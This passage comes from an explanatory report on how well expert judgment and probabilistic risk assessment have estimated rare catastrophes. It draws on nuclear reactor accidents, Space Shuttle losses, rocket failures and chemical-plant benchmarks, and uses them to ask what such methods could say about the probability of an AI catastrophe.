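That generation began in the 1990s with a joint project of the European Commission and the US regulator. It studied what happens after a reactor releases radioactive material, such as how the cloud spreads, how fast particles settle on the ground and how much radiation people absorb. Seven of its panels answered seed questions, with these accuracy scores:

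| Panel | Experts | Seeds | Performance weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread through the air | 8 | 23 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Dry deposition (particles settling) | 8 | 14 | 0.52 | 0.001 |
| Wet deposition (particles in rain) | 7 | 19 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Movement through animals | 7 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Movement through soil | 4 | 31 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Radiation dose inside the body | 8 | 55 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
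| Early health effects | 9 | 15 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

Equal weights did badly in three panels and performance weights in one. These scores come from the same seed questions that set the weights, so they probably overstate how well performance weighting did. In the dry deposition panel, 13 of the 14 true values were above the equal-weighted median. Most of the experts had apparently estimated too low, which equal weighting could not correct. But the joint project had chosen its panels with equal weighting in mind, so that the different groups involved would count equally.

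Every expert on the soil panel scored badly. Cooke and Goossens could find no good explanation and blamed the small number of experts and bad luck. The institutes that had built the computer models of soil, plants and animals could not supply anyone able to say how uncertain the models' parameters were. Experts could only give ranges for observable quantities, such as how much of a substance would reach a certain depth, so the analysts had to infer the uncertainty in the parameters from those ranges.

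The information scores roughly indicate how wide the ranges were, with higher scores for narrower ranges. For early health effects, the equal-weighted combination scored only 0.16. Someone who answers 10, 35 and 90 on a scale from 0 to 100 scores 0.10, so the panel's combined ranges covered most of the scale. For the spread of radioactive material through the air, the equal-weighted combination scored 0.86.

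All of these seeds tested knowledge of what happens after an accident, not whether the experts could judge how often accidents occur. The joint project also had a panel on late health effects, such as cancers that appear years afterwards, but Cooke and Goossens don't list it among the panels with seeds.

For NUREG-1829, published in 2008, the regulator asked a panel directly how often reactor pipes of different sizes break. It did not weight the panel's members by their answers to seed questions. Small leaks are common enough to provide some data, but no pipe of the largest kind had ever broken at a commercial plant, so nobody could score the estimates that mattered most for safety.

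A Dutch study of flood defences came somewhat closer to testing people's judgment of extremes. Seventeen experts estimated how far measured water levels would differ from predicted ones when the water was more than 3.5 metres above its usual level. For the seed questions, the analysts used the same kind of difference at about two metres, where they had records. Weighting the experts by their performance on the seeds gave an accuracy score of 0.40, while weighting them equally gave 0.05. The seeds were unusually close to the real question, but the analysts still had to assume that people who judge moderate floods well also judge extreme ones well.

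### From good ranges to small probabilities

Questions with known answers could help show whose estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe to trust only if people who are good at giving ranges for measurable quantities are also good at judging the chance of a very rare event. There are several reasons to doubt that they are.

The accuracy score tests probabilities of 5% and 45%, which are far from one in a thousand. An expert who scores well has shown that the true answer exceeds her 95% value about one time in twenty. By the rule of three, checking a 99.9% value the same way would take about 3,000 independent seed questions.

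The score also ignores the size of a miss. Suppose an expert says that a component's yearly failure rate is almost certainly below one in 100,000. If the true rate is one in 90,000 or one in ten, the score counts it as the same miss, because both rates are above her upper limit. That is reasonable for finding people with well-calibrated ranges, but it makes the score a poor way to identify people who confuse 0.1% with 0.001%.

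An analyst also cannot read a tiny probability off the combined distribution, because the classical model treats anything outside the analyst's chosen range as impossible. Suppose a panel estimates how many people AI accidents will kill in the next decade, and the values in its answers run from zero to one million. After the usual 10% extension, the range ends at 1.1 million. On a logarithmic scale starting at one death, it would end at about four million. Either way, the model gives 800 million deaths a probability of exactly zero, whatever the experts believe. The shape of the distribution within the range is also partly guesswork. Rongen and colleagues hid some of the values that experts had given and tried to reconstruct them from the others, but neither of the two kinds of curve they used could do it well.

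Cooke also designed a version for events that either happen or don't. Experts sort events into groups by probability, typically 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, and the analyst checks how often the events in each group occur. Events with probabilities of 0.1% and 0.001% would both go into the lowest group. An analyst could add groups for lower probabilities, but would need enough independent events to fill them. Hanea and Nane note that this version needs many more seeds than the usual one, that few people have used it and that the standard software doesn't include it.

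They advise analysts to ask seed questions in the same form as the real ones, because they see no reason why skill at one task would carry over to another. In the few studies that have compared two tasks, experts who gave better ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how strongly quantities depend on one another. Those two tasks are more similar to each other than either is to estimating the probability of a one-off catastrophe.

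A partial solution is to use rare but repeated events as seeds and ask for a range for their frequency. The ground beef question does this, with 200 positive samples out of 11,277, or 1.8%. The 48 experts' middle values averaged 533, or 4.7%, more than two and a half times the true number. The equal-weighted and performance-weighted combinations both had middle values close to the truth. A similar question about something that happens once in 10,000 cases would show whether an expert has a sense of numbers that small. But some very small quantities have proved extremely hard to estimate. For one in Cooke's 2025 data, the average of the experts' middle values was wrong by eight orders of magnitude.

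An AI catastrophe by 2030 has no such frequency to discover. If an expert puts the probability at 0.1% and is 90% sure it lies between 0.01% and 1%, no measurement will show whether that range contained the true value.

Cooke and Goossens think expert judgment makes sense only when a quantity could be measured in principle and the field has related measurements, as with a chemical's effect on people when there are data from animals. If analysts can't find questions with known answers that are relevant to the real question, they should aim for something more modest, such as describing the range of expert opinion. By that standard, the published medians for AI catastrophe are summaries of opinion. Colson and Cooke add, citing earlier work, that nobody may be able to predict an outcome that depends heavily on how people behave. The chance of an AI catastrophe depends partly on what companies,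 governments and attackers decide to do.

In the 2022 tournament, people's short-run accuracy showed no clear relation to their estimates of long-run risk. Seed questions about AI could still show who has realistic expectations of how fast AI models improve, and those expectations strongly affect estimates of catastrophe by 2030. But two experts with the same good record on AI progress could still give 0.1% and 0.001% for a catastrophe, and the classical model would weight them equally.

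## How do nuclear engineers calculate accident probabilities, and did the record bear them out?

To estimate the chance of a reactor accident, nuclear engineers usually split it into smaller failures that are common enough to have records, such as a pump that doesn't start, and combine the probabilities of those failures. They call this method probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), and seldom ask an expert for the overall chance outright. The usual result of a PRA is a core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year) that severely damage the fuel in a reactor's core. By the end of 2012 the world's power reactors had run for more than 15,000 reactor-years and several cores had melted, so people can compare small estimated probabilities with what happened, which they can't do for AI catastrophe.

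### Multiplying small numbers

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown stops the chain reaction, so the plant still needs electricity for its cooling pumps. A hypothetical plant loses grid power once every ten years. It has two backup diesel generators, each of which fails 1% of the time, and the core overheats if both fail.

An engineer would draw this as an event tree. The tree begins with an initiating event, here the loss of grid power, and splits at each safeguard into a branch where it works and a branch where it fails. The frequency of a path is the product of the numbers along it. For the path on which both generators fail, that is

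0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year, or 1 in 100,000.

The 1% comes from a fault tree, which works backward from a failure to its possible causes. The engine might not start (0.5%), a circuit breaker might not close (0.3%), or someone might have left a fuel valve shut after maintenance (0.2%). Any one of these would disable the generator, so the engineer adds their probabilities. If two things had to go wrong together, she would multiply them. Most of the numbers come from operating records, and the rest come from expert judgment.

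She then does the same for every other initiating event she can think of, and adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in core damage. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) counts 4,260 fault trees and 21,730 basic failures and errors in the PRA of one Swiss plant, Leibstadt. The documentation runs to more than 10,000 pages.

Multiplying the two 1% figures is only right if the generators fail independently. Engineers speak of a common-cause failure when one cause, such as a flood or a batch of bad fuel, disables several safeguards at once. Suppose a tenth of each generator's failures have a cause that also stops the other. Then there is a 0.1% chance that both fail for the shared reason, and each also has a 0.9% chance of failing by itself, so the frequency is

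0.1 × (0.001 + 0.009²) ≈ 0.00011 a year, or about 1 in 9,000.

That is eleven times the first answer, although each generator is as reliable as before. A third generator hardly helps if the shared cause stops it too. It would cut the frequency to 1 in 10 million if failures were independent, but here it cuts it only to 1 in 10,000.

The fraction of failures that share a cause is also hard to measure. By the rule of three, to show that it is below a tenth, an engineer needs about 30 generator failures, none with a shared cause. If generators fail once in every hundred attempts to start, collecting 30 failures takes about 3,000 attempts.

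*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju 2014) describes how a tsunami in 2011 disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant at once. If each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a given year and the failures were independent, the chance of exactly 12 failing in the same year would have been about one in 100 billion.

### From guesses to the Reactor Safety Study

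The first attempts to estimate the probability of an accident for a whole reactor went badly. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) reports that when the US Atomic Energy Commission studied the worst possible accident in 1957, some of the experts it consulted refused to give a probability. In the 1960s a contractor produced two estimates for the commission. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that the first, based on operating data, was that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of operation. The second, which combined judgment with data on failures, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion per year. The commission's staff thought both estimates were useless.

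A few years later, the manufacturer General Electric calculated that the chance of a reactor failing to shut down when something went wrong was less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put it between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Much of the argument was about failures with a shared cause. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the regulators, had included electrical fires and manufacturing defects in his estimate, and a manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays of a reactor in West Germany.

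In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to try again using event trees and fault trees. Stephen Hanauer, one of the commission's advisers, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Sixty people worked on the study for three years and looked closely at two plants. By the time they finished, Congress had moved regulation to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which published the report as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400.

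Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five in either direction. For the hundred reactors the United States expected to have by 1980, that meant one melt in 200 years. They thought most melts would do little harm outside the plant. They put the yearly chance that an accident at any of the hundred reactors would quickly kill a thousand people at one in a million, the same as for a meteorite strike.

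The Reactor Safety Study acknowledged that nobody could prove it had considered every possible accident, but judged it unlikely to have missed an important one. It also cited as significant the some 200 reactor-years that American reactors had run without melting any fuel. By the rule of three, this record only rules out melting rates above 1.5% a year per reactor, which is 300 times the rate the study calculated.

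### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

The study's summary drew so much criticism that the regulator appointed seven outside experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the study's estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty, but could not say by how much.

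They found errors in both directions. The team had too little data for many components and no good way to quantify common-cause failures, which probably made the result too low. It had also used cautious assumptions borrowed from regulation and ignored operators' ability to improvise, which made the result too high. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 had involved both common-cause failure and improvisation. It damaged more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important for safety, which affected many safeguards at once, and the operators kept control with emergency repairs.

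Lewis and his colleagues also doubted the team's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and human error added almost nothing to the risk. They wrote that no tree can be complete in a mathematical sense. But they considered the method sound and wanted the regulator to use it more, especially to decide which hazards deserved attention.

Even people who thought the Reactor Safety Study too pessimistic agreed that it understated the uncertainty. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* estimates that the study's average probabilities were most likely 12 times too high and that its error bars were 13 times too narrow.

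The regulator accepted the review in January 1979. Its chairman sent Congress a policy statement saying that the commission no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). Its staff could still use the trees to rank possible accidents and compare designs. They could use them to estimate the absolute probability that a system would fail only if they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or err on the safe side.

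Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The pumps that normally carried heat away had stopped, and their backups didn't work because of a maintenance error. A relief valve opened as it should and then stuck open, so cooling water slowly escaped. The operators thought the valve had closed and shut off pumps that the core needed.

Before 1975, safety work concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk, and the accident combined all three. Six months before the accident, Lewis and his colleagues had complained that the regulator's research and rules didn't reflect this finding.

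The study was right about the kind of accident to worry about, but the team had not foreseen this one. Bartel explains that the team had analysed a reactor from another manufacturer, and that its trees included no sequence in which operators misread an instrument and turned off the pumps they needed. The study's total therefore omitted that sequence.

The accident is only limited evidence about the total. Suppose American plants had run for 500 reactor-years by then, in line with the "several hundred" that Lewis and his colleagues mentioned. The chance of at least one melt in that time would have been 2.5% at a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and 12% at 1 in 4,000, the top of the team's own range. If the study had been 12 times too pessimistic, the chance would have been only 0.2%. Robert Budnitz, one of the seven reviewers, said decades later that the frequencies were "more or less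 right".

### Eight accidents in 15,000 reactor-years

The worldwide record is a stronger test. Raju counted eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years, or one per 1,906 reactor-years. Three were at Fukushima, two at Saint-Laurent in France, and one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany.

He compared this with manufacturers' and operators' estimates for newer designs. The French company Areva calculated a core damage frequency of about 1 in 1.4 million for its EPR reactor, and Westinghouse calculated 1 in 2 million for its AP1000. Officials in India gave 1 in 10 million for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam. If all the world's reactors had been as safe as Areva calculated the EPR to be, the chance of even one accident by 2012 would have been about 1%.

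Raju used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the true accident rate is as low as claimed. He first treated all rates as equally plausible. For the EPR, this gave a probability of about five in a trillion trillion, which rose to only three in a billion billion when he counted Fukushima as one accident. When he allowed for the possibility that reactors had become safer as the industry gained experience, the probabilities rose but stayed below one in 10 billion.

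His calculation shows that reactors in general have been far less safe than that. It is weaker evidence about the new designs, because none of the eight accidents happened in one. Raju also assumed that safety had improved at most fiftyfold since the first commercial reactors. Areva's figure is more than 700 times lower than the average rate in the record, so his model was almost bound to make it look implausible.

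### The regulator's reply

PRAs of operating plants had given much higher figures than one in a million. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) collected recent results for 61 American reactors. The results ranged from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 and averaged about 1 in 20,000. The report was the US regulator's answer to critics who, after Fukushima, had compared PRA with simple accident counts.

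Its main objection was that such counts treat all reactors as identical. Even among American plants, PRA estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, because some sites have more earthquakes or floods and some plants have more backup equipment. Reactors in other countries vary even more. The counts also treat a reactor in 1975 as equivalent to one today, though operators have rebuilt and re-equipped plants after every major accident. For a fleet of 100 American reactors, PRAs from the mid-1990s implied about one core-damage accident every 100 years, and recent ones imply about one every 200 years. Siu and colleagues attributed the fall partly to safer plants and partly to better models.

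PRA matches the record much better when the comparison covers only American reactors. They had one core-damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. From that record alone, Siu and colleagues estimated that the true rate could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250 per reactor-year. The PRA average is within this range. If that average was right for the whole period, the chance of at least one accident was 17%.

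The objection about changes to plants has a weakness. Anyone who discounts each accident because engineers have since fixed the fault that caused it will always get a rate below the historical one. The lower rate is fair if the known faults were the main danger, but the next accident may come from a fault nobody has found yet.

### A narrower count

The number of accidents depends on what counts as core damage. Siu and colleagues quote the industry's standard definition, which requires damage to enough of the core to affect public health outside the plant if the radioactive material escaped. Three of Raju's eight accidents look doubtful by that standard. In *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) found that 50 kilograms of the more than 100 tonnes of fuel melted at Saint-Laurent in 1969, and that one of more than a thousand channels melted there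 in 1980. They concluded that 10 to 30 fuel elements overheated at Greifswald in 1989 without melting. They left out all three accidents because less than 1% of the core was involved.

Fukushima is also hard to count, because three reactors melted down after one tsunami. Raju counted three accidents, since all three reactors had contributed to the total of reactor-years. That is correct for calculating the average number of damaged cores per reactor-year. But a test of whether the record is too bad to be explained by chance needs independent events, and the three meltdowns are closer to one independent event than to three.

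The table compares several accident counts with the PRA average of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, the expected number of accidents in 15,247 reactor-years is 0.76. The last column gives the probability of at least as many accidents as were counted, assuming that rate and that accidents are independent.

| What counts | Accidents | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 20,000 |
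|---|---|---|---|
| Raju's full list | 8 | 1 in 1,906 | 1 in 700,000 |
| Raju's list, Fukushima as one | 6 | 1 in 2,541 | 1 in 7,000 |
| More than 1% of the core | 5 | 1 in 3,049 | 1 in 900 |
| More than 1%, Fukushima as one | 3 | 1 in 5,082 | 4% |
| The same, without Chernobyl | 2 | 1 in 7,624 | 18% |

Some people leave out Chernobyl because the Soviet design was so different from Western ones. The last row excludes the accident but still counts the reactor-years of similar Soviet reactors, which makes PRA look slightly more accurate than it should.

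Every rate in the table is 2.6 to 10.5 times the PRA average. But that average describes recent American plants, and most of the reactor-years come from older or foreign ones. With the mid-1990s figure of about 1 in 10,000, the chance of three or more accidents rises from 4% to 20%. So under a strict definition of core damage, the PRA estimates were probably too low by a factor of a few, and luck or the choice of plants could explain much of that gap. The record rules out a thousandfold error for the plants that were running, though Raju's comparison with the manufacturers might suggest one.

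### Scoring the near-accidents

Because there have been so few accidents, researchers can learn more from near-accidents, called precursors. At Fukushima Daini, a few kilometres from the plant that melted down, the same tsunami caused heavy flooding, but one of the four outside power lines survived and the staff managed to keep all the reactors cool.

Engineers score a precursor by how close it came. They take the plant's PRA, enter what actually failed, and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed as well. They can do the same for a fault that had no consequences. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* has the example of an emergency coolant pump that turns out to have been broken for some time. Adding up the scores and dividing by the reactor-years gives an estimate of the core damage frequency:

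core damage frequency ≈ sum of all scores / reactor-years.

If 400 reactor-years produced twenty precursors, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending in core damage, the estimated chance of core damage would be 20 × 0.001 / 400, or 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year.

Wheatley and colleagues report that the US regulator's own precursor study estimated a rate of about 1 in 430 for 1969 to 1979. That is 46 times the figure in the Reactor Safety Study. The regulator's estimate may be somewhat too high, because it gave Three Mile Island a score of 1, as if the valve could not have closed. Wheatley and colleagues found that the American rate then fell by about two orders of magnitude, which they attributed to the changes that followed the accident. The rate averaged about 1 in 17,000 from 1980 until their 2018 paper, very close to the 1 in 20,000 from recent PRAs.

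This is the best evidence that PRA totals for existing American plants are about right, but it is only partly independent of PRA, because the precursors are real events whose scores come from PRA models. A model that gives too little weight to common-cause failures will make both the plant and its near-accidents look safer than they are. Wheatley and colleagues also mention that the regulator's models had not captured 30% of the significant American precursors from 2000 to 2010. Engineers can score such an event after it happens, but the ordinary PRA total leaves it out.

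Their results for other regions are rougher, because they had to convert scores from an international severity scale. For Japan, South Korea and India together, the precursors excluding those of 2011 imply a rate of about one core-damage accident per 7,000 reactor-years. Over the region's 2,800 reactor-years, that rate gives about a one-in-three chance of at least one such accident. An accident somewhere in the region was therefore not very surprising, but no one could have foreseen from the summed scores that three cores could melt in one week.

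### Comparing plants and adding up totals

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) has been most accurate where engineers could check its individual estimates. Siu and colleagues report that the regulator compared PRA figures with operating records for five kinds of safety system. The figures agreed reasonably well with the records for four of them, and there was too little data to judge the fifth. Experts' early guesses about the frequency of initiating events, which can start an accident, were too high.

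The method has also been good at finding weak points. In the 1975 study, a problem with a check valve, which lets water flow in only one direction, contributed the most to the risk of one of the two reactors. By the time of the Lewis review, the problem had already been dealt with at reactors that shared it. The study also drew attention to the danger of losing all electric power. The regulator didn't issue a rule about that danger until 1988. Loss of power later destroyed the reactors at Fukushima.

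Comparing the risks of two versions of a plant is easier than calculating the risk of either, because many errors cancel out. Suppose a PRA gives a risk of 5 in 100,000 for an existing plant and 3 in 100,000 for the same plant with an extra pump. If the engineers overlooked earthquakes that add 10 in 100,000 to both, the real figures are 15 and 13 in 100,000. The estimate for the existing plant was a third of the real figure, but the estimated benefit of the pump, 2 in 100,000, was right. American regulators therefore look at the change in core damage frequency when an owner proposes a change to a plant, and they treat an increase of one in a million per reactor-year as small.

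The errors don't always cancel. If the overlooked hazard is a flood and the extra pump sits in the same basement as the others, the PRA will also overstate the pump's benefit. Comparisons between designs are reliable only when the omitted hazards affect both in roughly the same way.

Everything the engineers left out makes their estimate of the total risk too low. The 1975 study covered only reactors at full power, but a later French study found that the risk can be just as large while a reactor is starting up, shutting down or refuelling. About a quarter of the safety-related events at power plants in the database that Wheatley and colleagues compiled happened during these phases. The Union of Concerned Scientists complained that probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) assume that ageing does no damage, that the steel vessel around the core never fails, and that workers make fewer mistakes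 than they really do. Siu and colleagues acknowledged that the published uncertainty ranges usually leave out ageing, sabotage and the chance that the model itself is wrong. Even without these, the ranges typically span a factor of ten or more.

The 1975 study and recent probabilistic risk assessments both imply one core-damage accident every 200 years for a fleet of about 100 American reactors. Siu and colleagues called this agreement largely a coincidence, because only the recent figure includes estimates for earthquakes and fires.

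Some accidents and near-accidents support a total of around 1 in 20,000, but none support the manufacturers' figures for new reactors. Frank von Hippel, one of the seven reviewers in 1978, doubted that anyone could use the method to establish with high confidence that a core melt was much rarer than experience had already shown. The new designs may well be safer, since their engineers learned from earlier PRAs and accidents. But by the rule of three, confirming a rate of one in a million would take three million reactor-years without an accident, or about 7,500 years for the world's 400 or so reactors.

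## How did small failure probabilities fare elsewhere in engineering?

Nuclear engineers' estimates for existing American reactors were probably within a factor of a few of the truth. Estimates in some other industries were much less accurate. In the early 1980s, NASA managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. NASA flew the shuttles 135 times and lost two of them with their crews, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003.

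### A thousandfold disagreement at NASA

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the *Challenger* accident, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that if the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

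Estimates for the main engines varied just as widely. An independent engineer who advised NASA thought they would cause a failure on 1 or 2 missions in 100. NASA's engineers said 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers said 1 in 10,000, and NASA's managers said 1 in 100,000. Feynman made a rough estimate from the test record. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously about 16 times, but only three of those failures came in the second half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new kind of fault. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so his guess implied a chance of at least 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before adding the faults that engineers knew about and had not yet fixed.

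The solid-fuel boosters, which caused the *Challenger* accident, belonged to a type of rocket with a much longer record. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, found that 121 of all nearly 2,900 earlier solid-rocket flights had failed, about 4%. Many of these were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature rocket. He thought great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000. A shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk.

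NASA officials replied that those rockets were uncrewed, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

They also took earlier successes as evidence of safety. On several flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. The erosion was only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in a test, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, and that nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight. Nuclear engineers would have counted such flights as precursors and raised their estimate of the risk. The 24 flights before the accident were weak evidence of safety, since by the rule of three they excluded only risks above about 1 in 8 per flight.

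### What changed between the estimates

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, lists the main estimates of the chance of losing the crew. The table combines them with the two that Feynman reported.

| Year | Who, and on what basis | Chance per flight | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | J. H. Wiggins Co., engineering judgment | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Benjamin and colleagues |
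| 1983 | R. K. Weatherwax of SERA Inc., relying more on failure data | About 1 in 35 | Same |
| By 1986 | NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 | Feynman |
| By 1986 | Working engineers | About 1 in 100 | Same |
| 1995 | NASA, first in-house probabilistic risk assessment | 1 in 131 | Benjamin and colleagues |
| 1998 | NASA, similar, unpublished | 1 in 234 | Same |
| 2003–2010 | NASA, full assessments after *Columbia* | 1 in 90 to 1 in 61 | Same |

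If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of losing at least two shuttles in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 per flight, the chance would still have been under 1%. It would have been 39% at the engineers' 1 in 100 and 90% at Weatherwax's 1 in 35. Two losses are too few to show whether the engineers or Weatherwax came closer, since any constant risk from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19 would fit the record. But the estimates based on counts of real rocket failures did far better than the 1982 estimate based on engineering judgment.

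NASA later recalculated the risk of the early flights with its final model, which drew on thirty years of flying, and put the risk for the first flight at 1 in 12. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights. So even the engineers who said 1 in 100 may have been too optimistic by a factor of about eight. The recalculated figure could be somewhat too high, though, because at a constant risk of 1 in 12, the chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss would have been only 12%.

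Most of the difference between the early estimates and the later one came from what NASA learned about two dangers. Before the accidents, engineers knew that the boosters' O-rings could fail in the cold and that insulating foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter, but they thought both unlikely to cause a disaster. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that even a detailed risk assessment just before *Challenger*'s last flight would have put the risk at only about a fifth of its real level. They assumed that analysts at the time would have given the boosters and the debris the low probabilities that NASA gave them at the end of the programme, so the estimate is partly a judgment.

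Changes to the shuttle also altered its risk. The redesign after *Challenger* cut the risk by about 40%. NASA later stopped using Freon to apply the foam, which unexpectedly led to more debris strikes and raised the risk by about 80%. Changes after *Columbia* reduced it by about 35%. Hamlin found that the risk fell by almost a factor of ten over the programme, mostly in steps after accidents.

*NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle* reports that NASA used mathematical risk analysis for the Apollo moon programme, dropped it because the results were unacceptably pessimistic, and then designed the shuttle without it. NASA might have found some of the shuttle's problems earlier if it had kept using the analysis.

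### New rockets

New rockets have often failed. Benjamin and colleagues compiled the records of 19 launch systems up to 1999, 15 of which had flown at least five times. Of those systems' first five launches, 28% failed, compared with 7% of all launches. According to *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, risk assessments underestimate these early failures partly because analysts usually model a mature vehicle, whose designers have already found and removed many of the faults.

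Analysts seem to miss more of the risk when a design is new or the work is hurried. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the total initial risk of the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, which engineers developed under extreme time pressure, was about ten times the known risk. For the American Atlas, it was about three times the known risk. For Delta, whose designers replaced the unreliable parts of an existing rocket, the two were about equal. These ratios are rough because nobody had made a full risk assessment of those rockets, so the researchers had to infer the known risk from later failures.

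A rocket's total risk typically fell by half over about 40 flights, as engineers fixed each fault that had caused a failure. AI developers can learn from small failures in a similar way, but they can't wait for a few catastrophes to find out what they missed. They also replace their models much more often than space agencies replace rockets.

### Several teams, one plant

Researchers can also test risk estimates by asking several teams to analyse the same plant. If the highest estimate is a thousand times the lowest, at least one team must be wrong by a factor of more than 30, whatever the true figure is.

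The European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra in Italy organised four such exercises for nuclear plants, mostly in the 1980s. They covered system reliability, common-cause failures, human error and event sequences (Poucet 1991, *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*). Ten teams studied common-cause failures in a backup water supply at the Grohnde reactor in Germany (*European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, 1987). Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the exercise on human error (Poucet 1988, *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*).

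*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes an early exercise on system reliability in which the teams were overconfident. Their estimates were spread much more widely than the error range each team gave. A reader who saw only one team's report would therefore have thought the answer much more certain than it was.

Lauridsen and colleagues reported on a later exercise, the ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams assessed a plant that stores ammonia, a toxic gas, and six of them calculated how often various accidents would happen. Their answers differed by up to four orders of magnitude. Some of the disagreement came from unclear questions. For example, one team considered a leak from 10 metres of supply pipe and another from 1,000. The organisers then specified the pipe lengths, hours of use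 and number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated.

| Accident | Highest estimate divided by lowest, at first | With common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch pipe | 6,800 | 44 |
| Rupture of a pressurised tank | 26 | 33 |
| Break between a ship and its unloading arm | 1,400 | 620 |
| Break between a truck and its unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
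| Catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Agreement improved greatly for the pipes, but the estimates for the truck's tank moved further apart. The organisers traced the remaining differences to which failure data the teams chose and which causes they included. Some teams took different numbers from the same data source.

The teams also disagreed about how bad an accident would be. For the large refrigerated tank, some took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that all the ammonia escaped at once, while others assumed the concrete wall around the tank would hold the liquid. For a ship's tank breaking and spilling ammonia onto the water, the teams' estimates of how much would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%, and their estimates of the distance at which the gas could still kill about 1% of people ranged from 185 to 3,100 metres.

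These differences carried through to the overall risk. For accidents with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, the teams' estimates of the number of people affected ranged from 20 to 2,000. The Dutch safety limit at that frequency was ten people, so all six teams put the plant over the limit. However, the organisers had invented an unusually dense population around it. The decision would have depended on which estimate was right if the limit had been 200 people instead of ten.

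The six teams agreed more closely on how the accidents ranked by likelihood. All of them put the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely, and four put the break at the ship's unloading arm among the most likely. The seventh team didn't use probabilities and instead counted how many independent things had to go wrong for each accident. It ranked the truck's tank among the most likely accidents and the ship's arm among the least likely. Lauridsen and colleagues explained that counting safeguards is of little use without also considering how often each one fails.

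### Why parts are easier than whole systems

Failure probabilities for single parts and safety systems have a better record, as the US regulator's comparison for nuclear plants showed. This is mainly because the same part is used in many places. If a thousand identical pumps each start once a month, and one start in 200 fails, engineers will see about 60 failures in a year, enough to estimate the failure rate to within roughly a quarter. A count also includes failures from causes nobody had thought of, which a calculated total for a whole system leaves out, so Ullian could count failed boosters without needing a theory about O-rings.

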